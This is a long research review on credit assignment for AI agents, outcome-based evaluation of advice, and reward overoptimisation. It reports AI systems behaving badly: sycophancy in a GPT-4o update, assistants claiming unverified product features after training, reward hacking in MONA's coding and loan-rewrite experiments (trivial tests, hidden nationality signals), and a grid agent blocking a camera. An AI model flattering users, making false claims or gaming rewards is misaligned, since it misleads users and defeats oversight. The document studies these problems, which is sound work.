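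Step scores nevertheless helped on the longest tasks, which averaged more than 60 turns under outcome-only training. The untrained model's attempts at these tasks mixed good and bad turns more than its attempts at shorter ones, and giving every turn the same credit can't separate the good turns from the bad. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this may explain the benefit, but they did not test it directly.

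### Comparing turns across attempts

Agents often reach the same situation, such as the same web page, in several attempts at a task. A method called GiGPO groups the turns where this happens and compares the rewards that followed, without a separate reward model.

In the laptop example, attempts 1 and 2 both reach the specifications page. Their rewards have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so checking the chip gets +1 and overlooking it gets −1, which makes the mistake stand out more clearly. But the choice to open the page still gets −0.58 in attempt 2, because the comparison at the search results uses each attempt's final reward.

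*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, which blends the local comparison with the ordinary advantage of the whole attempt:

weight on the local comparison = 0.5 + 0.25 × c, up to a maximum of 1

Here c measures how improbable the model's response was, relative to its average response in that attempt. A typical turn gets 75 percent of its credit from the local comparison, and a turn twice as surprising gets all of its credit from that comparison. The idea is that an improbable response often marks a point where the model could have acted differently.

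The researchers tested GACA on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters:

| Source of credit | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Whole attempt only | 85.9% |
| Local comparison only | 84.6% |
| Best fixed blend | 93.1% |
| GACA with its weights shuffled among turns | 88.5% |
| GACA | 96.9% |

The shuffled version's results suggest that it matters which turns get the higher weights. GACA's lead is 24 points over the 72.8 percent that the researchers quote for GRPO from earlier work, but only 11 points over their own test of whole-attempt credit. Even these figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers trained one model for each setting and chose the best point in its training using the same tasks. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, GACA completed 81.0 percent of tasks.

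*Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further by combining the attempts into a single map of situations and outcomes. It computes the value of each situation from all the transitions in the group, then credits an action with its gain over the value of the situation where the agent took it. In the laptop example, the search results have a value of 0.25 and the specifications page has a value of 0.5, so opening the page gets +0.25 in both attempts, including the one that failed. This is temporal-difference learning applied to one group of attempts, and it depends on the attempts having situations in common.

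Research agents rarely repeat a situation exactly. In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) have the agent write summaries of its work and cite the turns that provided important evidence. The agent could cite every turn, so the method also looks for similar turns in other attempts at the same question. In a successful attempt, a cited turn gets extra credit. That credit increases if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite the turn, and is removed if a failed attempt also cites it. In a failed attempt, a turn gets an extra penalty if at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite it. A useful turn in a failed attempt still gets the ordinary penalty.

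On BrowseComp-Plus, which requires long searches through a fixed collection of documents, Self-Credit beat the best competing methods by 8.5 percentage points with a smaller model and 5.6 with a larger one. The test had 83 questions, so these leads are about seven and five questions.

### Looking back from the result

Hindsight credit assignment asks how much more likely an action looks once the outcome is known. The practical difficulty, as *GraphHCA* (2026) explains, is estimating the probability of the action given the outcome. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, use the language model itself for this:

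1. After an attempt ends, they add its final observation to the text that the model had seen before each action.
2. The model computes how likely it would have been to write the same action with and without this addition. If the likelihood score rises from 0.20 to 0.30, the ratio is 1.5.
3. They divide each ratio by the attempt's average. With an average of 1.2, this action gets a weight of 1.25. Limits on the weights prevent extreme values.
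4. They multiply the discounted final reward by the weight, smooth the result between neighbouring turns, and compare it with the results of other actions in the same situation.
5. They add this local credit to the ordinary advantage of the whole attempt, but drop any negative local credit in successful attempts.

With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, RELACE completed 96.4 percent of ALFWorld tasks and 79.4 percent of WebShop tasks. These results are 5.5 and 5.6 points above GiGPO, but the WebShop result is only 0.8 points above the closest competitor. The competitors' figures come from other papers.

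The method mainly separates useful from incidental actions in successful attempts. In attempt 2 of the laptop example, the final reward is zero and stays zero when multiplied by any weight, so opening the specifications still scores below average, however relevant the model rates it in hindsight. Chakrabarti and Indurthi caution that their weights measure relevance, not causal contribution.

### What reruns and text logs can reveal

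Zhang's survey states two results about when an action's contribution can be determined from data. The first applies when an experimenter can restore the exact situation before an action, try both the action and an alternative from there, and finish every run with the same policy and scoring rule. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of the action's contribution, but only relative to that alternative and that way of finishing the task. For example, checking the graphics chip may contribute a lot compared with buying at once, but nothing compared with asking the seller.

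It is difficult to restore an earlier state exactly. Feeding the earlier text back into a model may not reproduce its internal state, and it can't restore a website whose stock has changed. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical runs to measure how much they differ.

The second result is that a text log alone may not reveal even whether an action helped or hurt. Imagine an agent that can place orders through system A or system B. A status light is green half the time and red half the time. The agent sees the light, but the log leaves it out. It uses A when the light is green and B when it is red, and every order succeeds. Two different worlds fit this log:

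| | Green light | Red light |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | A succeeds, B would have succeeded | B succeeds, A would have failed |
| World 2 | A succeeds, B would have failed | B succeeds, A would have succeeded |

In the first world, B always works and A works half the time, so choosing B raises the success rate by 50 percentage points. In the second, choosing B lowers it by 50 points. Both worlds produce identical logs, so collecting more of them can't determine whether choosing B helps or hurts.

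The problem of hidden causes arises here too, because the agent's choice depends on something missing from the log. Logging the model's entire input would avoid this, but the same full input rarely occurs twice, so methods such as GiGPO group turns by what the agent currently sees. A group can then include two agents looking at the same page when only one has already put a laptop in the basket. Step scores and hindsight weights are also only predictions of an action's contribution. Developers can check them by rerunning a sample of turns, as Liu and colleagues did with their critic.

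### Outcome checks and step scores

Checking the outcome catches failures that aren't obvious from any single step. Each tool call by the trailer-editing agent might have looked careful, but the agent never delivered a trailer. Checking the final answer also catches fluent reasoning that leads to the wrong number, and solutions that avoid mistakes by doing nothing.

Step scores can show when a success was lucky. An agent that buys a suitable laptop without reading the specifications passes the outcome check, although the same habit will fail with other shoppers. Step scores can also show where the first error occurred in a long failed attempt and give credit for the sound work before it.

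Models can game both kinds of check. Cheng and colleagues found that long, repetitive answers sometimes passed the automatic answer check, and that rewarding them could make training collapse within five updates. Using step scores early and outcomes later worked best in the trailer experiment, but someone has to notice when the two begin to diverge. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, warn that this becomes harder if the step-level signals used for training and for evaluation share the same assumptions about progress. For example, an evaluator that also counts activity as progress would have rated the agent that kept calling tools favorably.

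### Effects that come after the task

All these rewards arrive at the end of a task, usually within hours. The effects on a user's life come much later and are not logged. The laptop agent gets its reward when the purchase meets the program's listed requirements. The shopper may find out months later that the laptop is too heavy to carry to work, or that a cheaper one would have been enough. Zhang describes credit assignment as largely unsolved for personal assistants and other agents whose final reward may be subjective or "delayed indefinitely".

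Finer credit assignment and reruns can't supply this missing information. A developer can reset a simulated shop and try a different purchase, but nobody can rerun a real shopper's year to see what would have changed. The store would still need a long-run holdout to measure the later effect.

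## Judging advice by its results instead of immediate approval

Most personal advice, unlike a laptop recommendation, comes with no list of requirements that developers can check it against, so they often ask users whether they liked the answer. In April 2025, OpenAI gave user approval more weight in training ChatGPT and withdrew the updated model within days.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the rewards already in use. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy.

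Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some in-house testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts and launched the update.

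The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update that added the thumbs data also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably increased the sycophancy further, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI does not say how much each change contributed.

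The A/B tests missed the problem because they measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. A model trained partly on those ratings should do well on these tests whether or not its advice is any good. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B tests look good. It also takes testers' impressions more seriously now, but testers also judge a conversation without knowing how the advice turned out.

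### Foresight value and hindsight value

*RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, proposes showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate an assistant's advice. Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the assistant has just influenced that guess.

Write s for the facts, such as whether a laptop runs a certain program, and z for the user's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is how well things turn out on average for that user when the facts are s. It depends on z because the user's state of mind determines what they do next. The paper defines two values:

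foresight value = average of U(s, z) over the facts as the user now believes them to be

hindsight value = average of U(s, z) over the facts as a separate simulator predicts them

The assistant's words affect the foresight value by changing both what the user does and what the user expects. They affect the hindsight value only by changing what the user does, as long as the simulator predicts the facts without reading the conversation.

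The laptop in the earlier example has a 60 percent chance of running the shopper's program. Buying it is worth 1 if it runs the program and −1 if it doesn't, and not buying is worth 0. After a confident yes, the shopper believes the chance is 95 percent and buys. After "I can't confirm that", the shopper still believes it is 60 percent, spends effort worth 0.1 on checking, and buys only if the laptop runs the program.

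| | Confident yes | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight value | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Hindsight value, simulator predicts 60% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Hindsight value, simulator predicts 80% | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Hindsight value, simulator predicts 95% | 0.90 | 0.85 |

As with the star ratings, judging in hindsight instead of foresight moves the honest answer ahead of the confident yes, here even when the simulator is somewhat too optimistic. The assistant can't raise the simulator's 80 percent by sounding more certain, so it gains nothing by raising false hopes. A badly wrong simulator can still reverse the ranking, as the last row shows, though the assistant didn't cause the error.

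The protection covers only the forecast. The evaluator also remembers the conversation and may still give a charming assistant a higher rating.

### Training on simulated outcomes

The researchers tested the idea on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Each task offered three options with a price and eight features. The assistant could see the features, some of which were unspecified, while the user had to ask about them. Training worked as follows:

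1. A simulated user with one firm requirement talks to the assistant, then chooses an option or none.
2. The simulator reveals the outcome, such as whether the chosen television really has 8K resolution.
3. A judge compares two such experiences and picks the more satisfactory one.
4. Training makes the assistant more likely to give the kind of answers that the judge preferred.

The comparison group skipped the second step. The assistants were language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter model served as user, simulator and judge. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of task.

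The user's choice was scored by its "true utility". Buying an option that fails the requirement scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. Buying a suitable option scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest one scores 1.

In the shopping task, the 7-billion-parameter assistant had an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 with immediate feedback, but a true utility of −0.71. With hindsight, its rating fell to 0.41, but its true utility rose to 0.18. Using the assistant's own small model as the simulator also worked, giving a true utility of 0.12. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility in the restaurant and course tasks.

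The researchers then recruited 200 people to try the 8-billion-parameter shopping assistants. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again and decided whether to return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
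| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A store that looked only at the first row would think the two assistants were about equally good. People's first ratings correlated with true utility in the hindsight group but showed no significant correlation in the other group.

The differences after the outcome are large, but the study used only ten shopping tasks with assistant answers written in advance, so it captures less of the variety of real conversations than 200 separate conversations would. The outcome was also the same kind of fact that the hindsight training had rewarded, and participants did not have to live with a real purchase.

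In a follow-up, *Machine Bullshit*, the same group (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how training on immediate feedback changed an assistant's claims about products. Across 1,200 shopping tasks, they varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product. When the listing did not show whether the product had the feature the shopper wanted, the assistant claimed it did in 20.9 percent of cases before training and 84.5 percent afterwards. When the listing showed that the feature was missing, such claims rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent.

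Liang and colleagues also gave the model multiple-choice questions about the features and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. These probabilities changed much less than its claims to shoppers. The training seems to have affected what the model told shoppers more than what it could work out. This helps explain why a different reward could improve its honesty without teaching it anything about televisions.

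### Errors in the simulator

The researchers checked their simulated shoppers against people in ten tasks, each judged by 30 participants. The model preferred the same store as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95 percent of the time. If its true rate of agreement with the majority on stores were 74 percent, it would still match in all ten tasks about one time in twenty. The participants were also assigned a shopping goal, whereas a real customer can lose interest.

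*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) tested this on 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, a language model read the messages so far and wrote the customer's next one. A second model rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy.

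Simulated messages were only 0.09 steps too close to buying for customers who eventually paid, but 0.40 steps too close for those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1 percent of their messages, compared with 13.5 percent for simulated ones. After a sales pitch, simulated customers weighed the offer 75 percent of the time, while real ones did so 45 percent of the time. Telling the simulator that it could act bored or impatient mostly shifted the error to the buyers. An assistant trained with these simulated customers could learn that pressure keeps people interested when it drives them away. However, the simulator produced almost no false purchases, so a reward based only on sales might be less affected.

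Tests with simulated users may also miss problems that build up over a conversation. In *PRISM-X* (2026), when a human user became more sycophantic, the model tended to become more sycophantic in its next reply. With simulated users, it tended to become less so. A simulation could therefore make mutual flattery seem to fade on its own, even though it tends to escalate with real people.

Even if a simulator's predictions don't depend on the assistant's words, training on them can teach the assistant to recommend products the simulator overrates. Suppose laptop A suits 80 percent of buyers and the simulator predicts this correctly, while laptop B suits 60 percent but the simulator predicts 90 percent. The assistant will learn to steer shoppers to B, although no one has manipulated the simulator.

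*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a system where one model proposes ways to improve language models and another predicts how well they will work. Early in training, a fixed predictor gave feedback comparable to that of a regularly updated one, but the fixed predictor became less reliable as the proposals changed.

The simulator's training data also matters. Developers could ask people which of two predicted outcomes is more realistic, but the answers don't record how often each outcome occurs. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) reports that a standard method of learning from comparisons moved 33 to 43 percentage points of an initially accurate model's probability to outcomes outside the reference set. More comparisons did not fix this. Training on the outcomes themselves moved at most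 1.4 points.

Real outcomes can also replace the simulator when the task is forecasting. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a model on past events while hiding everything that became known after the prediction date, then rewards it according to what happened. It is harder to train a model to give advice this way, because advice changes what people do. Past records show what happened after the advice people received, but not what would have happened if a new assistant had advised them.

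### What hindsight leaves out

A simulation has to stop somewhere. *RLHS* includes a proof that stopping after N steps misjudges the difference between two assistants by at most

γ^(N+1) × the largest possible difference

where γ is the discount per step. With a daily discount of 0.99, the limit after 30 days is still 73 percent of the largest possible difference. After a year it is about 2.5 percent. A month of simulated use would show that a laptop can't run a program, but not that its battery fails in the second year. The proof also assumes that the simulation is right about the period it covers.

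Some losses stay hidden even within that period. In the human study, participants who bought nothing received no further information. If an assistant wrongly told them that no product was suitable, they never found out, so their second rating could not reflect the mistake.

Buyers can also fail to notice a loss. In one of the paper's examples, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with hindsight said only the $950 model had them, so the shopper bought it. The outcome looked fine because the racks were adjustable, but the shopper had overpaid by $180.

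A simulation can show what would have happened if the user had chosen differently, which real life seldom does. When the researchers tested a version with this information, true utility and ratings both improved. Outside a simulated shop, however, someone has to predict how the rejected options would have turned out.

### The case for judging by foresight

Suppose a shopping assistant persuades a shopper that a laptop only needs to open their video program, then recommends a cheap one that can open it but can't export a film. The laptop meets the agreed requirement, so the recommendation counts as a success when the outcome is checked. Lowering the requirement earned the assistant no immediate reward, but it made the later reward easier to get.

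Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, removes the incentive for it by giving up on learning from later outcomes. Instead of crediting an action with all the rewards that follow it, MONA credits it only with

immediate reward + overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later

The optimisation counts only the overseer's immediate judgment, which takes later consequences into account. In the laptop example, persuading the shopper to accept less would earn credit only if the overseer thought it was good for the shopper, and the later sale could not add to that credit.

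Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on a language model that had to write ten tests for a programming task and then a program that passed them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole task. The program's reward depended on how many of the tests it passed.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer. For example, if the task is to find the largest number in a list and the answer is 7 in every test, a program that always prints 7 passes. Measured rewards rose, but the programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. MONA used the same rewards but didn't pass the second reward back to the test-writing step. Its measured rewards were lower, but its programs did better on the held-back tests. The pattern appeared across ten training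 runs per method, although the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

Another MONA experiment is directly relevant to hindsight simulation. A model had to rewrite loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on each loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that using nationality would improve the score. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances more favorably than those of an otherwise identical English applicant. MONA prevented this when another model judged the rewrites directly. But the hidden signals returned when the researchers instead judged each rewrite by giving it to a fixed copy of the model and scoring the resulting loan decision.

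That last set-up resembles hindsight simulation, with the fixed copy as the simulated user. It failed because the score rewarded decisions based on nationality. In the shopping experiments, the score was right but the users' expectations were wrong. Which method is safer therefore depends largely on whether the assistant can more easily corrupt the forecast or the measure of the outcome. A check that a television has 8K resolution is hard to corrupt, but a user's report of being satisfied with their life is easier, especially if the same assistant has spent months shaping their expectations.

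Farquhar and colleagues respond to the hindsight proposal by arguing that, for future systems beyond human ability, it will be safer to judge by foresight and deal with sycophancy in other ways. MONA doesn't prevent sycophancy, because a flattering answer can win approval in a single step. The assistant still has an incentive to make the overseer think its advice will turn out well, so MONA alone would not have stopped the confident yes about the laptop.

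MONA also reduces performance, because an assistant trained this way won't learn a good strategy if the overseer can't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend it for early 2025 systems, whose reward hacking they thought developers could still detect and fix.

The overseer's estimates are also hard to automate. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied a small grid game from the original paper in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. It can score twice by blocking a camera and pushing in a second box. In the original data, ordinary training led to this exploit 91.5 percent of the time, and MONA with perfect approval never did. Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned model. The best version also never exploited the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time, compared to 99.9 percent under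 perfect approval. The training runs were short, and the lack of exploits is little evidence of safety when the agent rarely completes the task.

### Following people after they get advice

The experiments described so far used simulated outcomes or a fact about a product. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, measured how people were doing two to three weeks after a conversation. The researchers, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most were randomly assigned to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. About 95 percent returned for the follow-up.

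Of those who discussed a personal issue, 75.6 percent reported following the advice, compared with 59.5 percent in the control group, whose chatbot also offered suggestions. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62 percent followed it.

The researchers combined ten mood and health questionnaires into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue scored 0.09 points lower than the control group, who had chatted about hobbies (95 percent interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). At the follow-up, they scored 0.02 points lower (0.07 lower to 0.04 higher), so personal advice had no detectable lasting benefit or harm compared with the hobby chat. An assistant trained on people's mood at the end of the conversation could have learned to steer them away from personal issues.

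People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed suggestions about their hobbies. Motivated people may both act on suggestions and feel better for other reasons, so the difference doesn't show that the advice worked. How often users follow advice would therefore be a poor surrogate for whether it helps them.

The study can't show whether either conversation was better than none, because the control group used a chatbot too. A measure of general well-being may also miss useful results. A good tip about negotiating a salary could raise someone's income for years without changing their answers to a mood questionnaire three weeks later. Participants had only one conversation, and a filter blocked messages it classified as harmful, so the findings provide little evidence about people in crisis or those who rely on a chatbot every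 day.

Repeated use of a purpose-built tool may help more. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several institutions, students used a well-being app about three and a half days a week. The app helped them maintain or increase some positive feelings, such as calm, but had no detectable effect on negative ones.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people through five days of relationship advice from AI. How competent and useful they found the assistant, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information. Seeking its advice could also affect how willing they were to ask other people. The trial measured attitudes and behaviour towards advisers, so it doesn't show whether anyone's relationships improved.

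Akbulut and colleagues also cite experiments in which sycophantic advice made people less inclined to be considerate towards others. Someone who receives such advice may remain pleased with it even if it ends up harming a friend, so asking the user again a month later might not reveal the harm.

### Using later outcomes in training

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI companies should offer at least one mode that aims at long-term well-being. It would measure users' regret and progress towards their goals some time after the conversation, as well as effects on other people. Users would choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them like a coach. They could also overrule the assistant's objections, to keep the company from imposing its own idea of a good life.

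Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that such outcomes are hard to turn into training signals. In the British trial, assistants with access to personal information left people 0.05 points better off at the follow-up than assistants without it, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.08. Detecting that difference took roughly 2,000 people and several weeks. Training compares thousands of answers, many of which probably differ by less.

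Follow-ups of this size are therefore more useful for comparing finished assistants than for rewarding individual answers. They can also provide real outcomes for training a simulator to give feedback on the many answers that nobody will follow up.

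## How optimisation breaks a surrogate and how to detect it

Training on predicted outcomes instead of star ratings removes one way to earn reward without doing good, but it can create others. A surrogate becomes as easy to exploit as star ratings when some action raises it with less effort than a real improvement would take, and training explores widely enough to find that action. Past data are little help in predicting this because they come from a time when nobody was trying to raise the surrogate that way.

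### Clickbait and weekly notifications

Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks as a surrogate for purchases. If past ads were informative, people clicked because the product interested them, so clicks were correlated with purchases. A clickbait ad gets clicks from people who have no interest in the product, so that correlation no longer holds.

Suppose that of every 100 people who clicked on past ads, 60 stayed on the seller's website for more than a minute. Of those who stayed, 16 percent bought something, compared with 1 percent of those who left sooner, so 100 clicks led to 10 purchases. A new informative ad would get 300 clicks, and 60 percent of those people would stay. A clickbait ad would get 1,000 clicks, but only 5 percent would stay. An index based on clicks alone predicts 30 purchases from the informative ad and 100 from the clickbait ad. An index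 that also uses time on the website ranks the informative ad higher, because it still predicts 30 purchases from that ad but only 17.5 from the clickbait ad.

The extra surrogate makes gaming harder but not impossible. If the advertiser hides the button that closes the page and 60 percent of the clickbait's visitors stay for a minute, the better index also predicts 100 purchases. Athey and colleagues note that using several tests as surrogates reduces the problem of "teaching to the test" in schools. But a school rewarded for all the tests can still teach to all of them.

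The same thing happens with the notifications sent every seventh day, an example from the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe. Past changes that brought more users back on day 7 also tended to bring more back on day 60, probably because the changes had made the product more useful. The notifications raise activity on day 7 without improving the product.

Day 60 doesn't fall on the notification schedule, so the long-run result might expose the shortcut. If the platform had chosen day 63 as its long-run metric, the notifications would have raised that number too. A late measurement is a safeguard only if the shortcut doesn't also raise it.

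### Spending a budget on visits

Suppose an app's past records show that each extra visit is associated with 0.6 more units of long-run value to the user. The app can gain visits by improving its content or by nagging people with reminders, and it has a budget of 3.

| | Better content | Nagging |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one extra visit | 3 | 1 |
| Extra visits for a budget of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Value predicted by the index | 0.6 | 1.8 |
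| True value per extra visit | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| True value in total | 0.6 | −0.3 |

Nagging beats the alternative three to one on the index, although it leaves users worse off. The surrogacy assumption fails because, for the same number of visits, the long-term outcome still depends on whether the app nagged users. Comparability also fails because the past records contain no nagged visits, so the value estimated from those records is wrong for such visits.

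Adding nagged visits to the records can repair comparability without solving the problem. If half of the extra visits in the records came from nagging, each extra visit would predict 0.25 units. The index would value the content plan at 0.25 and the nagging plan at 0.75, and still choose nagging. When visits are the only surrogate, the index gives both kinds of visit the same weight, so the plan that adds more visits wins whenever that weight is positive. If more than six-sevenths of the extra visits came from nagging, the weight would turn negative, and the index would reject better content too.

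The index needs another signal that separates nagged visits from visits due to better content. Suppose one user mutes the app's notifications for every five nagged visits, while better content leads to no muting. With a weight of −3.5 on muting, the index values a nagged visit at 0.6 − 0.2 × 3.5, or −0.1, which is correct. But if the trained system also controls the app's layout, it can raise the index by making the mute button hard to find.

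### Why rare reversals are weak evidence of safety

The workshop's experts considered it rare for an early gain to turn into a later loss. Their experience comes mostly from changes that people designed. Product teams usually choose among a few versions, and they may reject an idea such as hourly reminders as irritating before testing it. Training doesn't screen out such ideas unless someone builds that check into the reward.

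The risk also grows with the number of candidates. Suppose one in every 1,000 possible changes does harm while raising the index more than any harmless change could. A team that tests five changes has a 0.5 percent chance of including a harmful one. A search through 10,000 changes has a more than 99.99 percent chance of including one, and if it does, it will select a harmful change because those score highest. Reversals can therefore be almost certain in a system trained on the index even if they are rare in the platform's archive.

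Researchers commonly measure how far a policy has moved by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original policy. This is zero if both give every answer equally often, and it grows as the new policy favours answers that used to be rare. If a system produces n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, then

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compares this method, called best-of-n sampling, with reinforcement learning. Choosing the best of five samples gives a divergence of 0.8, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives about 10. Reinforcement learning moves a policy much further because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced.

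The same divergence can mean different amounts of optimisation, because reinforcement learning may also change a policy in ways unrelated to the reward. When Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning and selection by the score each reached on the reward model, the true results were much more similar. Selection can therefore also do damage if there are enough candidates.

Small choices can also accumulate. If a platform makes 100 launches, each time picking the best of five versions of a separate feature, and the choices are independent, the divergences add up to about 81. A platform that judges every launch by the same surrogate may therefore optimise it heavily over several years, even though each decision is between only a few options.

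### How the true reward rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues studied what happens as a policy earns higher and higher scores from an imperfect reward model. Human judgements were too expensive, so they instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices, then optimised language models to score highly on these smaller models.

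The true score rose at first and later fell, while the predicted score kept climbing. Researchers call this overoptimisation. It is a form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the true score:

best-of-n: true score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β × log d)

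Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly overoptimisation erodes it. In the best-of-n formula, the score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence at the peak. In the formula for reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. Larger reward models and more data gave better true scores.

Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. Suppose a predicted score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve with the same spread. On average, half of an answer's predicted lead is then noise, so an answer that scores 2 points above average is truly 1 point better, and one that scores 4 points above average is truly 2 points better. Stronger selection therefore keeps helping. For the true score to fall, the errors must behave differently from this noise, for example because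 the reward model misjudges the kind of answer that scores highest. Nagging is such a case, since the visits that are easiest to produce differ in kind from those in the records.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of data behind the reward model. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that

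true gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and σ is the spread of true rewards among answers. The factor p, at most 1, describes how well comparisons made for one prompt carry over to another. A small K prevents the policy from concentrating on the best answers. If M is small, there are too few comparisons to identify those answers, and moving the policy further brings no more gain. With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37 percent.

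Aouad and colleagues then trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger reward model. For each model, they found the amount of selection that gave the highest true reward. This amount grew roughly as the formula predicts, much more slowly than M or its square root. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on log M without the square root fitted almost as well. The experiments used best-of-n selection and a mathematical approximation to reinforcement learning, so they did not test the law on trained policies.

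The formula is mildly encouraging for late outcomes. With p = 1, a store with 1,000 comparisons based on how purchases turned out after a year has a limit only 28 percent below that of a store with a million comparisons based on star ratings. But the first store may fall far short of its limit, because in Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

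More star ratings would not solve the second store's problem. The formula assumes that the comparisons reflect the true reward, apart from random noise. If they reflect approval instead, a larger dataset makes the reward model better at predicting approval, and the gain it supports is in approval.

### Return visits as a reward for assistants

Waiting longer for a signal doesn't necessarily make it harder to exploit. For example, a person who returns to an AI assistant a week later is in effect giving another opinion of it, and flattery may improve that opinion as much as good advice does.

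The case for using return visits is that people have had time to find out whether the assistant helped. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company cares more about whether people accomplish what they came for than about clicks or time spent. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. This reasoning works when users notice bad advice, since a shopper whose new laptop can't run the program they need has a reason to stay away. But if the assistant wrongly assures someone that a quarrel was the other person's fault, they may never discover the mistake.

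*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version of the model instructed to treat their actions as justified or to one instructed to treat them as unjustified.

| | Agreeable version compared with critical version |
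|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 10% lower |
| Rating of the answers' quality | 9% higher |
| Stated likelihood of using the AI again for similar questions | 13% higher |

A developer who rewarded return visits would probably have favoured the agreeable version, which left people less willing to apologise or make amends. But the last row records intentions stated just after a conversation, and people may not act on them. The critical version was also one-sided, so some of the difference may come from a dislike of unfair criticism. A balanced assistant might lose fewer users. The published study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), added an experiment in which some participants believed a person had written the reply. Agreement had a similar effect on their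 judgement of the conflict.

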